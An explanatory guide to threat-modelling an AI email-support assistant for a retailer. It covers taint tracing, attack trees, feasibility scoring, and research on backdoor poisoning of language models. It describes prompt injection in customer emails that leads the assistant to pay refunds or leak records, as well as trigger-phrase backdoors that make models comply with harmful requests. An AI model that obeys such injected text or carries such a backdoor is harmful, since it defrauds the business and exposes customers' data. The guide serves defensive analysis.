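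The prompt builder adds the retailer's instructions and retrieves a note from March that reads, "Parcel late, gave $10 credit." The assistant wrote the note based on the customer's own account. From here on, the email and the note can influence everything the model produces. The prompt builder can read any customer's notes, so a bug could put another customer's information into the prompt. The model might also misread the note and treat a single credit as a regular arrangement.

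Next, the model outputs a request to look up order 4471. It relies on the tool handler for this because it has no access to the database itself. If the tool handler accepts any order number, the model could turn 4471 into 4417 by mistake, or it could follow an instruction in an email to look up a stranger's order. Either way, the assistant would fetch the wrong person's address. The tool handler can prevent both by looking up only orders that belong to the account in question, so the team does not have to predict which will happen.

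The lookup returns the price of the lamp, which the retailer's software wrote, and the delivery notes, which the customer wrote. A document search returns the refund policy, which an employee wrote. All three can influence the decision to pay. The search tool should be able to read documents but not change them. If the model follows an old policy that allowed returns for 90 days instead of 30, it will refund goods returned too late.

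The model then requests a refund of $64. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into acting for them. To judge the possible harm, he considers the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tool. With the refund tool as planned, the attacker could request $200 refunds repeatedly. The tool handler therefore needs its own checks. It can compare the amount with the price paid, refuse a second refund on the same order, and send money only to the card used for the purchase.

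The last outputs are the reply and a new note. The reply can repeat anything in the prompt, so a misreading could reveal a wholesale price or promise a replacement lamp that is out of stock. An email can also name a reply address different from the one it came from. The mail server is allowed to send to any address, though it only needs to send to the one in the customer's record. The note goes into the store for use with the customer's next email.

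### Taint tracing

*Taint tracing* means marking untrusted data and following it to every action it can affect. Singapore's CSA includes it in its addendum on agentic AI, which it put out for consultation in October 2025 and published in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* describes a strict form, in which a workflow that has received untrusted data either loses access to every sensitive tool or needs fresh authorisation from a person for each use.

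For a first pass, the team needs only a printed diagram and a red pen. Somebody colours the arrow that brings in the email, then every arrow leaving a component that a red arrow enters. On the mailbox assistant's diagram, the red spreads to the prompt, the model's output, the lookups, the refund, the reply and the note. Through the note, it also reaches the prompt for the customer's next email. A system that cleared its marks at the end of each conversation would miss that last connection.

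The price in the order record stays uncoloured because no customer can write to it, so checking the refund amount against that price is worthwhile. If the check instead asked the model whether the refund seemed reasonable, the whole path would be red, because customers can influence the model's answer.

Data flows are harder to trace the more freely the agent chooses its next step. NVIDIA distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At level 0, one request produces one call to a model. At level 1, the system makes several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model chooses among branches at fixed points, and the designers can still list every path. At level 3, the model decides freely when to use tools and when to stop. It can loop, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

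The mailbox assistant is at level 3. If it could pick any of its four tools (record lookup, document search, refund and reply) at each step, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 possible five-step sequences and 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ten-step sequences. NVIDIA calls taint tracing at this level "almost intractable" in the general case, because untrusted data can loop back to any other component.

The strict rule also works badly here because every task begins with an email from a stranger and so is tainted from the start. NVIDIA counts completing a purchase and sending an email as sensitive actions, and a refund surely belongs with them. Under the strict rule, an employee would have to approve every refund and reply, so the retailer would save little by having an assistant.

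The retailer could instead make the refund process less autonomous. One call to the model would extract the order number and the complaint from the email, and ordinary code would do the rest in a fixed sequence: find the order, check the price and date, look for earlier refunds, and pay or refuse. The email would still influence the result, but only through two pieces of data that the code can check. The process would be less flexible, since a customer with an unusual problem would have to wait for a person.

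The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG), which represents nearly 650 companies, welcomed taint tracing in its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025). But it asked how companies could identify tainted flows without building "entirely new, resource-intensive systems", and how each should define trust, given that firms differ in industry and size. The concern about resources applies more to software that tracks taint in a running system than to colouring in a diagram, which takes an afternoon. AmChamSG suggested that companies could define trust by adopting a data classification scheme or using an existing trust framework.

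#### Mapping a client onboarding system

The examples in CSA's addendum include coding assistants, automated fraud detection and automated client onboarding. Onboarding is the most similar to the mailbox assistant because a stranger supplies the input in both.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to open business accounts. An applicant uploads identity papers and a description of the business. The agent extracts the details, compares them with a public company register and a sanctions list, and writes a summary with a risk rating. It opens accounts for low-risk applicants itself and sends the other applications to a compliance officer.

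To map this workflow, the bank's team would note who wrote or maintains each item. The applicant wrote the papers and the description. Public authorities maintain the register and the sanctions list, although the company may have filed some of the details in the register. The agent wrote the summary, partly from the applicant's words, so it is tainted too.

The compliance officer may be reading text that the applicant has shaped, so the review may be less independent than it looks on the diagram. An applicant who could influence the risk rating might avoid review altogether. The bank could use ordinary code to select applications for review, based on the register and the sanctions list, and show the officer the original papers beside the summary.

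The retailer has the same weakness, because an employee who approves a $300 refund after reading only the assistant's summary is relying on the assistant that the approval is meant to check. AmChamSG asked CSA for more guidance on what counts as "adequate" human oversight, especially for irreversible decisions and for agents that act faster than people can follow. For the mailbox assistant, a reasonable minimum would be to show the employee the email, the order and the earlier refunds, and to allow enough time to read them.

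### "Never do" limits

Microsoft recommends asking early which actions a system should never take, whatever the benefit. The retailer might decide that the assistant must never:

- refund more than the customer paid;
- send money to a new card or account;
- send a customer's personal details to an address that is not in that customer's record;
- change its own instructions or the refund policy;
- advise a customer to keep using a product that has caused an injury.

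These limits forbid an outcome regardless of the cause, so the team does not have to decide whether a wrongly addressed reply would come from prompt injection, a software fault or a model error.

However, each limit works only as well as it is enforced. Ordinary code can enforce the two limits on refunds by comparing numbers. Permissions can stop the assistant from editing its instructions or the policy. The limit on personal details is harder to enforce, because code can make sure a reply goes only to a set address but may not recognise a stranger's details in the text.

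No simple check can tell whether a reply contains dangerous advice. The retailer could have a person handle any email that mentions an injury, but customers do not always describe injuries in the expected words. One might write "my hand still tingles", for example. If the team cannot enforce a limit well enough, it should consider removing the feature. Microsoft also suggests considering this for features that a company cannot defend without unacceptable harm.

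A lot of harm can also occur within the limits. For example, a customer could lie about a cracked lamp and receive $64 without exceeding any limit.

### Starting from assets or from attacks

So far the team has started with what it wants to protect. It could instead have started with a list of known attacks and asked whether each would work on the assistant. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this second approach top-down and argue that it suits AI systems badly for three reasons.

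Companies build and run AI systems across many separate infrastructures, each with its own weaknesses. A weakness in one may matter only when combined with a weakness in another, so a team has to consider the system as a whole. Teams often know little or nothing about how a supplier built the model or data they are using. A team that starts from attacks has to trace every step of each attack through the whole system, then start again for the next one.

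Their own method examines the product once. The team records each capability that an attacker could gain over each asset, including those it assumes an attacker may have gained at a supplier. Separately, it describes each known attack by the capabilities the attack requires. Then it compares the two. If R is the set of an attack's requirements and F is the set of capabilities on record, the attack is in scope when

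for every r in R, there is some c in F that satisfies r.

The main example is a backdoor in an image classifier that screens advertisements. The attacker adds harmless images containing a particular pattern to the training data, so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless adverts. Later, the attacker adds the pattern to an offensive advert, and the classifier lets it through. The attack works only if the attacker can both add to the training data and control an input.

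For the mailbox assistant, anyone can meet the second requirement by sending an email. The first depends on the supplier, and the retailer has only its own written assumptions about the supplier. The comparison therefore shows the team which assumption to examine.

The method also helps specialists work together. A hardware engineer may know that a certain fault would let an attacker briefly alter a model's internal settings, but may not know which attacks on AI this would allow. If the engineer records the capability, someone else can match it to the attacks.

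The comparison has a weakness. As the paper sets out the procedure, each requirement can match any capability on record, even if one belongs to an employee and another to an outsider who has never met that employee. The authors do advise recording which adversary could gain which capability, and a team that skips this will put attacks in scope that no single attacker could carry out. (Joining steps into a workable attack takes further analysis.)

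Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the method on Enterprise RAG, a system that answers questions using a company's own documents. They listed seven assets, including the source documents, the language model and the database of searchable passages. For the database, they considered an attacker who could read the entries, one who could alter them, and one who could only add new ones. They judged the database and documents well protected, but found that carefully worded prompts might get past the filter around the language model. So they recommended concentrating on the filter.

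This shows that the method can be applied to a realistic system, but it is poor evidence that starting from assets finds more than starting from attacks does. The researchers tried their own method on one system, and no second team tried the alternative. A team that started from attacks would probably have checked for the same weakness early, since getting past a model's filters is among the best-known attacks on AI.

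A team that starts from attacks tends to miss accidents, because lists of attacks don't include them. It also tends to miss the ordinary weaknesses that make an AI attack possible. If the retailer's team began with prompt injection, for example, it might never consider the support staff's passwords. A team that starts from assets tends to miss any asset it forgot to list, such as the retailer's email account, and it may not know what attackers can do. If the retailer's team began with the refund money, it would soon think of stolen passwords, but it might not realise that a sentence in an email could operate the refund tool.

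Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that teams do best to combine the two approaches. It makes sense for a small team to start with assets, because people who know the business can identify them without security training, and then go through known attacks to look for anything they missed.

### Candidate threats to the mailbox assistant

The retailer's team can now list some candidate threats. It leaves out ordinary lies about damaged goods, which the retailer's fraud staff already handle. The threats on the list may not be credible, since the team has yet to rate how feasible each attack would be.

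| Candidate threat | Where it enters | Main assets at risk | What the team needs to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email contains instructions that make the assistant pay a refund or reveal a record | Customer's email or attachment | Refund money, customer records | Which checks in the tool handler work whatever the model outputs |
| An attacker poisons the supplier's base model so that it misbehaves when it meets a chosen phrase | The supplier's training data | Correctness of replies, refund money | What the supplier can show about the model's origin and testing |
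| An attacker signs in with a stolen employee login | Staff website | Customer records, refund money, internal documents | Whether a password alone is enough to log in, and what each employee can do |
| A false claim in one email becomes a note and affects a later decision | The assistant's notes | Refund money, correctness of replies | Whether refunds ever depend on notes |
| Someone poses as a customer and asks for that customer's new address | Forged or borrowed email address | Customer records, the customer's safety | Whether replies can include addresses, and where they go |
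| The assistant quotes an outdated policy, with no attacker involved | Internal documents | Correctness of replies | Who removes old documents, and how soon |

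## What makes an attack credible?

The retailer's list of candidate threats includes a forged email that anyone could send tonight and an attack on the supplier's training data that might take years. The team can split credibility into five parts and check each separately to decide which threats to spend time on.

- *A reason.* Somebody has to want the result. A fraudster wants money. A violent former partner wants an address, and may work much harder for it than a thief would.
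- *Access.* That person has to be able to reach an entry point. Anyone can email the assistant, but the staff website needs a login.
- *The means.* The attacker needs enough time, skill, knowledge and equipment.
- *A working path.* Every step from the entry point to the harm has to work in this system, with its existing checks in place.
- *A harm worth the effort.* The damage has to be serious enough to justify the team's work on preventing it.

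Splitting the question up helps because "that's unrealistic" can mean several things. An engineer who dismisses the stolen-login threat may think thieves don't want a shop's customer records, or may know that the login also requires a code from the employee's phone. Support staff might correct the first belief, and anyone can check whether the login asks for a code.

Accidents need no motive, so for the outdated refund policy, the team asks what would cause the mistake and how often that would happen. One old draft in the document store could be enough to cause it.

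If a threat fails on one part, the team should record which one. Suppose an attack fails because refunds go only to the card used for the purchase. The attack may work if the retailer later starts paying refunds as gift vouchers.

### Possible, feasible, likely and observed

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing.

An attack is *possible* if nothing rules it out. For example, an employee of the model supplier could secretly train the model to approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase. Being unable to rule this out doesn't help the retailer judge how hard the attack would be.

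An attack is *feasible* if somebody could carry it out with realistic resources. Anyone who can write a simple script could send the assistant 50,000 long, pointless emails and run up the retailer's bill with its supplier. Most people would gain nothing from this, so it may never happen.

An attack is *likely* if it is feasible and somebody has a good reason to try it. A customer who sends two emails about one parcel, hoping for two refunds, risks little and might gain $200.

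An attack has been *observed* if somebody has used it against a real system for their own ends. For example, criminals blur or crop company logos on fake login pages to get past software that recognises the logos. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) collected 100 such pages from the records of a commercial detector for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

An attack observed on another system may be impossible on the retailer's, because the retailer's system has different parts. A new product has no history, so the lack of recorded attacks on it is weak evidence of safety.

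Demonstrations by researchers are easy to mistake for observed attacks. For example, the people who extracted customer records from a Copilot Studio agent were security researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes this point about many supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning. In some of them, academics attacked a live product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. Some teams therefore score the theory behind an attack separately from the evidence that anyone has used it.

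### Rating feasibility with points

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, has engineers rate the feasibility of each attack as high, medium, low or very low. Engineers can choose their own rating method, but the standard gives three examples. One is the attack-potential method, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes and criticises. In this method, engineers rate the means an attacker needs by adding up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

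| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding a weakness, then developing and carrying out the attack | Up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | The skill the attacker needs | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | How closely the owner guards the information the attacker needs | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
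| Window of opportunity | How easily, and for how long, the attacker can reach the target | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | The tools the attacker needs | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Engineers then combine feasibility with the size of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces an example matrix from the standard, in which an attack that would do major harm has a risk value of 4 if its feasibility is high and 1 if it is very low.

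The retailer's team might score two of its candidate threats as follows, assuming the original plan for the assistant, in which the tool handler has no checks of its own.

| Factor | Injected instructions in an email | Poisoning of the supplier's base model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week of trying different wordings: 1 | Over six months, including the wait for the supplier to train and release a model: 19 |
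| Specialist expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Confidential, because the attacker needs to know what data the supplier collects and how it filters them: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, because the mailbox is always open: 0 | Difficult, because the attacker has to control a large amount of training data: 10 |
| Equipment | An email account: 0 | Computers for training test models: 4 |
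| Total | 4 (high) | 46 (very low) |

The team does not need to agree on every number. If a sceptic insisted that the injection would take an expert (6) a month (4) and some restricted information (3), the total would be 13 and the rating would still be high.

The table has no row for an attack's chance of success, although the same email may work once and fail the next time. For hardware attacks that succeed only sometimes, Breier and Hou count the repeated attempts as elapsed time. If a malicious email worked once in 500 tries, an attacker who sent 100 a day would need five days on average, which is within a week, so the score stays the same. A limit on emails from each sender would lengthen the attack and raise the score.

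#### Rating the whole path

The score has to cover every step up to the harm, including those after the model obeys a malicious email. Once the tool handler checks the card and the price, an attacker cannot use the email to send $200 to a stranger. The attacker could still get a refund for a lamp that arrived intact, but a customer can get the same refund by lying about the lamp's condition.

Breier and Hou have a precise test for cases like this. Let C(P) be the set of harms that an attack path P can cause, and v(P) the levels of the five factors it requires. A path P′ *dominates* P when

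C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) on every factor.

In words, P′ does at least as much damage and is no harder in any respect. Lying dominates prompt injection as a way to get a refund on one's own order, so with those checks in place the team can leave injection for refunds to the fraud staff. But lying about a lamp will not reveal another customer's address, so the team still has to study injection as a way to obtain records.

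#### How much the rating depends on assumptions

The standard's simplest example method is based only on where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network rates high, and one that needs physical access rates very low. An attacker could carry out either of the retailer's two threats over the internet, so both would presumably rate high, although the points method puts them at opposite ends of the scale.

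A weakness of the points method is that the same attack on the same component can get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who carries it out and whether the method has been published. Breier and Hou scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car's computer while it verifies its software. The first person to develop the attack needs months, which gives a total of 27 (very low feasibility). Once somebody has published the method, the total is 11 (high) for the car's owner, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee, and 21 (low) for a stranger who has to tamper with the car unnoticed.

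They recommend rating an attack as if the attacker were copying a published method, and giving no credit for a defence until there is evidence that it works. Both rules suit the mailbox assistant. Anyone can copy the wording of a successful malicious email, and a claim that the supplier's safety training would remove a hidden behaviour from the model should earn no credit until the supplier produces test results. Expertise scores also go out of date because, as Sinha and colleagues note, attackers now use AI to automate parts of their work, which lowers the skill they need.

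### Do attacks in research papers match real conditions?

To judge what attackers can do, a team might consult the thousands of papers on attacking machine learning. Many of the attacks they describe use *gradients*, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would alter a model's output, so an attacker can calculate the best changes instead of guessing. Calculating gradients directly requires access to the model's internals, though some attacks estimate them from repeated queries.

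Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and companies including Meta, reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention costs.

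For comparison, they examined a commercial phishing detector that had analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages in July 2022. It had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, and two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that seemed designed to fool the detector. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20. None of these tricks requires computing gradients, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

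This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The researchers admit that they cannot tell for certain how an attacker made a page. They also looked only at pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any page that fooled it completely.

A competition to disguise phishing pages showed how papers can mismeasure effort. Researchers often measure it by counting an attacker's queries to a model. By that count the winners were the most efficient, with 320 queries against 608 for the third-place team. But the winners were two specialists who submitted their last entry on day 42, while the third-place team was one person who finished on day 12, so the winners' attack could score as harder on the ISO scale despite using fewer queries.

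Real systems also have defences that a test on a single model leaves out. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before the content of a post matters, and usually can't tell which check stopped them. The mailbox assistant is easier to study from outside because it replies to attackers. A fraudster can use a reply such as "I can't refund more than the purchase price" to work out what to try next.

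Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that threat models should include the costs and benefits to both attacker and defender. They do not dismiss sophisticated attacks, since nobody can rule out that powerful adversaries will use them. Their argument makes prompt injection more worrying for the retailer. If attackers prefer easy methods, they would choose an attack that only requires writing an email.

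#### What access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) listed what each of the six most studied attacks on AI requires, then asked 271 industry practitioners what outsiders could access in their own systems. They found that the conditions for all six attacks existed in at least some systems, but that researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they do in practice.

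In a survey of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. By comparison, fewer than 11% of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and 30% took none. Only 6.6% said that outsiders had access to the training data itself.

There was a similar mismatch in the number of queries. About 37% of the practitioners allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and 16% set no limit. Under 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that the largest group of limited-query attacks needed.

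These figures have a margin of error of about six percentage points and rely on people's reports about their own systems, mostly in Europe and North America. The survey dates from 2023. The researchers did not send it to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that, like the retailer, rent a finished language model. The retailer can still ask the same questions about its assistant. Outsiders can send it text and read its replies but cannot see inside the model, and the plan does not limit how many emails they send.

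Later work has mostly supported the criticism without adding much evidence about real attackers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on cloud-based image classifiers. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on the real services. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it should not count as independent evidence.

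#### Red teams and realistic attackers

In a related complaint, Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI red teams often concentrate on the model, ignore easier routes to the same result, and imagine attackers without consulting evidence about real ones. For example, critics of work on jailbreaks have asked whether a web search could already find the forbidden information. If it could, a higher jailbreak success rate is a poor measure of the harm. Sinha and colleagues want red teams to write down a threat model and build profiles of attackers from records of real activity, as conventional red teams do. They accept speculative threat models for discovering new kinds of attack if the assumptions are realistic.

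Their evidence comes largely from a review of published papers, and a team may do threat modelling without publishing it. They also acknowledge an opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that borrowing the structure of cybersecurity could hold the field back while it is changing fast. That is a fair concern about procedures such as how to report a flaw, but a weaker objection to asking who would carry out an attack and whether they have an easier way.

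### How new evidence changed the estimate for poisoning

The retailer's team gave poisoning the maximum of 10 points for window of opportunity because it assumed the attacker must control a large amount of training data. This assumption was common until recently. Researchers usually expressed the requirement as a percentage, such as 0.1% of the training data, so larger models, which learn from more data, seemed harder to poison.

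Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). In the main comparison, the largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

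The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger, and they measured whether it worked by how unpredictable the model's text became.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, the attack would have needed about 260 million of the 260 billion tokens (small pieces of text), or roughly 155,000 documents at the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

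In smaller experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This held when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. It also held when the researchers poisoned *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, so that the trigger made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

The study left several steps of a real attack untested.

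- The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. They did not have to get them past a supplier's collection and filtering.
- They did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the later training that makes a commercial model helpful and safe. In one experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.
- They did not try to make an agent misuse a tool, and more complex behaviour might need more documents.
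- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are far larger.

The retailer's team can now revise its score. Publishing 250 web pages is easy, so the window of opportunity falls from 10 points to 1 and the total from 46 to 37. The rating is still very low, mainly because of the 19 points for elapsed time.

Those 19 points include months of waiting for the supplier to train and release a model. If the team counts only the attacker's own work, which takes up to a month (4 points), the total falls from 31 before the study to 22 after it, and the rating rises from very low to low. The waiting arguably belongs in the score because the attack cannot succeed without it, but an attacker can do other things in the meantime. The team can choose either method but should use the same one for every threat.

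The result also weakens part of Grosse and colleagues' criticism. They were right that few outsiders can alter 10–30% of a company's training data, but for language models the percentage now looks like the wrong measure.

The threat would be more credible if the retailer fine-tuned a model on old customer emails, because strangers would have written part of the training data. They would not have written the replies, whereas in the fine-tuning experiments the researchers controlled both the request and the answer. So the study doesn't show that such an attack would work, but the retailer would have good reason to investigate before fine-tuning.

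### Are the scores just opinions?

Two careful people can score the same threat differently, and a combined score can make a guess look like a measurement. Microsoft had this problem with DREAD, a scale its teams used in the early 2000s to rate damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A team would typically score each from 1 to 10 and take the average.

Discoverability, or how easily an attacker would find the weakness, caused particular trouble. Suppose two colleagues both give a threat 8, 6, 7 and 5 for the other four factors, but one gives discoverability a 2 because she thinks nobody will find the weakness, and the other gives it a 10 because he assumes somebody always will. Their averages are 5.6 and 7.2, which could move the threat far up or down a list. Microsoft eventually stopped recommending the scale, largely because its scores were inconsistent.

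The ISO points method has drawn similar complaints. Breier and Hou cite car industry specialists who found its results inconsistent and reported that analysts understood "window of opportunity" in very different ways. Published versions of this kind of scale also differ. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while the ISO example gives 17. An attack that takes three months and scores a combined 4 on the other factors would total 14 on the first scale and 21 on the second, which would change its rating from medium to low.

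Raters sometimes agree on how severe a threat is. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, had eight people from universities and industry re-score threats that one person had already rated for severity. They chose the same severity band as the first rater in 111 of 120 ratings. They had detailed instructions, two practice examples and a fixed description of the system, so the result shows how closely people can agree when they are well prepared. The ratings could still be wrong, since people who follow the same instructions can make the same mistake. Some of the agreement could also be chance, especially if most of the threats fell into one or two bands.

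The better reason to score attacks is that scoring exposes assumptions. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) had 39 experts rank ways of attacking a system, and their rankings varied. The researchers treated outliers among the experts as a reason to investigate, since an outlier may need training or may know something the others don't yet know.

The retailer's team can get this benefit by having two people score each threat separately and then compare the factors before the totals. If a data scientist gives poisoning 4 points for elapsed time and a security analyst gives it 19, they will soon find that only the analyst counted the wait for a new model, and they can settle that in a minute. If they had compared only the ratings "low" and "very low", they might have argued for much longer about whether poisoning was a serious threat.

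The written reasons are also more useful than the number when circumstances change. For poisoning, the team might record "very low, assuming that the wait for a new model counts as elapsed time, we do not fine-tune on customer emails, and nobody has shown a backdoor that makes a commercial model misuse a tool." If one of these assumptions stops being true, the team rescores the threat. Someone who thinks teams should rank threats by harm alone can also use the record to see how much the low rating depends on guesswork.

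## How do separate weaknesses combine into one attack?

A feasibility score has to cover the whole path from the entry point to the harm, so the team needs a way to find those paths. The team can miss them if it reviews one component at a time.

### Why every component can pass

Suppose four engineers each review one part of the retailer's mailbox assistant, as originally planned. The first finds that the mail server accepts email from anyone, as a customer-service mailbox must. The second finds that the prompt builder gives the model the full text of each email, which the model needs to write a sensible answer. The third finds that the tool handler can read customer records but not change them. The fourth finds that replies go to whatever address the assistant specifies, which helps customers who want an answer sent elsewhere. Each part works as intended, so all four pass. But a stranger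 could still send an email that makes the model open another customer's record and reply with the contents.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Its smallest example has three capabilities, where having the first two unlocks the third, which is forbidden. An agent with only the first capability is safe, and so is an agent with only the second, but together the two agents can reach the third. Checking each part separately therefore cannot guarantee that a system is safe. The proof does not show how often real systems have this problem.

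In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how often two "skills", the add-ons that people install to give an agent new abilities, form a dangerous combination when neither does so alone. They scanned 1,520 skills from a public registry for ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data to the internet. The 651 skills that individually passed form 211,575 possible pairs, and 22% of those pairs had at least one of the dangerous combinations.

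Many of these were false alarms, because the scanner only looks for telltale words and code. After a person checked a sample of 200, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks (margin 11% to 27%). Under a further assumption, that would be about 8,600 risky pairs, or 4% of the total. Checking skills one at a time could not have found them. But people don't install skills at random, so the figure doesn't show how many users have a risky pair.

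### Attack trees

An *attack tree* is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives an example with opening a safe as the goal at the top. Below it are four ways to reach that goal: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop. The attacker has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. Eavesdropping needs both steps, so it is an AND node.

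To find the cost of an attack, the team estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since the attacker can choose it. An AND node costs as much as all its branches combined.

Here is a small tree for the mailbox assistant, with invented costs. It is written as an outline, which Schneier finds easier than drawing for complex trees.

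- **Obtain a customer's new address (OR): $100**
  - Bribe a support employee: $5,000
  - Log in to the staff website (AND): $1,700
    - Steal an employee's password: $200
    - Obtain the code sent to the employee's phone: $1,500
  - Make the assistant email the address (AND): $100
    - Find wording that the model obeys: $100
    - Receive the reply: $0

The team can now test a defence on paper. Suppose that once the assistant has opened a customer's record, the retailer lets it email only the address in that record. To receive the reply, the attacker would have to break into the customer's mailbox, which might cost $800. That would raise the cost of the third branch, and of the whole attack, to $900. If the retailer made this branch cost $10,000, the attacker would switch to the staff website, and the whole attack would cost only $1,700.

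In a similar example from Schneier, bribing the person who knows a safe's combination costs $20,000, until the owner pays that person better and the bribe rises to $80,000. The cheapest attack then costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats.

The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker. A violent former partner may already know the password to the customer's mailbox. Receiving the reply then still takes no effort, and the restriction gives no protection. The team should therefore recalculate the total effort for each kind of attacker it takes seriously.

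Schneier recommends giving a finished tree to someone else to add attacks, and repeating this over several months if necessary, but he admits that people can always forget one. A forgotten alternative can make the goal look more expensive than it is, but never cheaper, so the team should treat the cost at the top of the tree as an upper limit.

### Multiplying probabilities

The same tree can show how likely an attack is to succeed. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, the formulas are

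AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the steps or branches below the node. The second formula works out the chance that every branch fails and subtracts it from 1.

Suppose an attacker emails the assistant to obtain a customer's address. The email gets through the spam filter with probability 0.9, and the model obeys it with probability 0.1. Outgoing mail is unrestricted, so the reply always reaches the attacker (1.0). One attempt succeeds with probability

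0.9 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.09.

The attacker can try again, and only one attempt has to work, so repeated attempts are branches of an OR node. For 20 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.09)²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

A model that refuses nine out of ten malicious instructions gives little protection against a patient attacker. Halving the share it obeys, to one in twenty, would still leave the attacker with a more than 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

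Restricting recipients works better. Suppose it cuts the last factor from 1.0 to 0.05, where the remaining 0.05 allows for gaps such as the assistant copying the address into its notes and repeating it in a later conversation. Each attempt now succeeds with probability 0.0045, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 9%. The attacker would need about 420 attempts to get back to 85%.

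Some versions of the OR formula give the probability of the attack most likely to succeed, not the probability that at least one attack succeeds. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) uses the example of a thief who wants somebody's PIN. The thief can steal a notebook containing it (0.07), or intercept the victim's transactions and break their weak encryption (0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095). The paper takes the larger value, 0.07. A thief who tried both would succeed with a probability of about 0.079. The team should decide which probability it wants before it compares two trees.

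#### Where the numbers come from

The probabilities multiplied along an attack path are usually guesses, and small disagreements about each step become large ones about the whole path. *strideSEA* (2025), a method that combines STRIDE with attack trees, has analysts rate each step as low, moderate or high and converts the ratings to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Three moderate steps in a row would give 0.5³ = 0.125. If "moderate" meant 0.3 instead, the result would be 0.027, and if it meant 0.7, the result would be 0.343, nearly 13 times as high.

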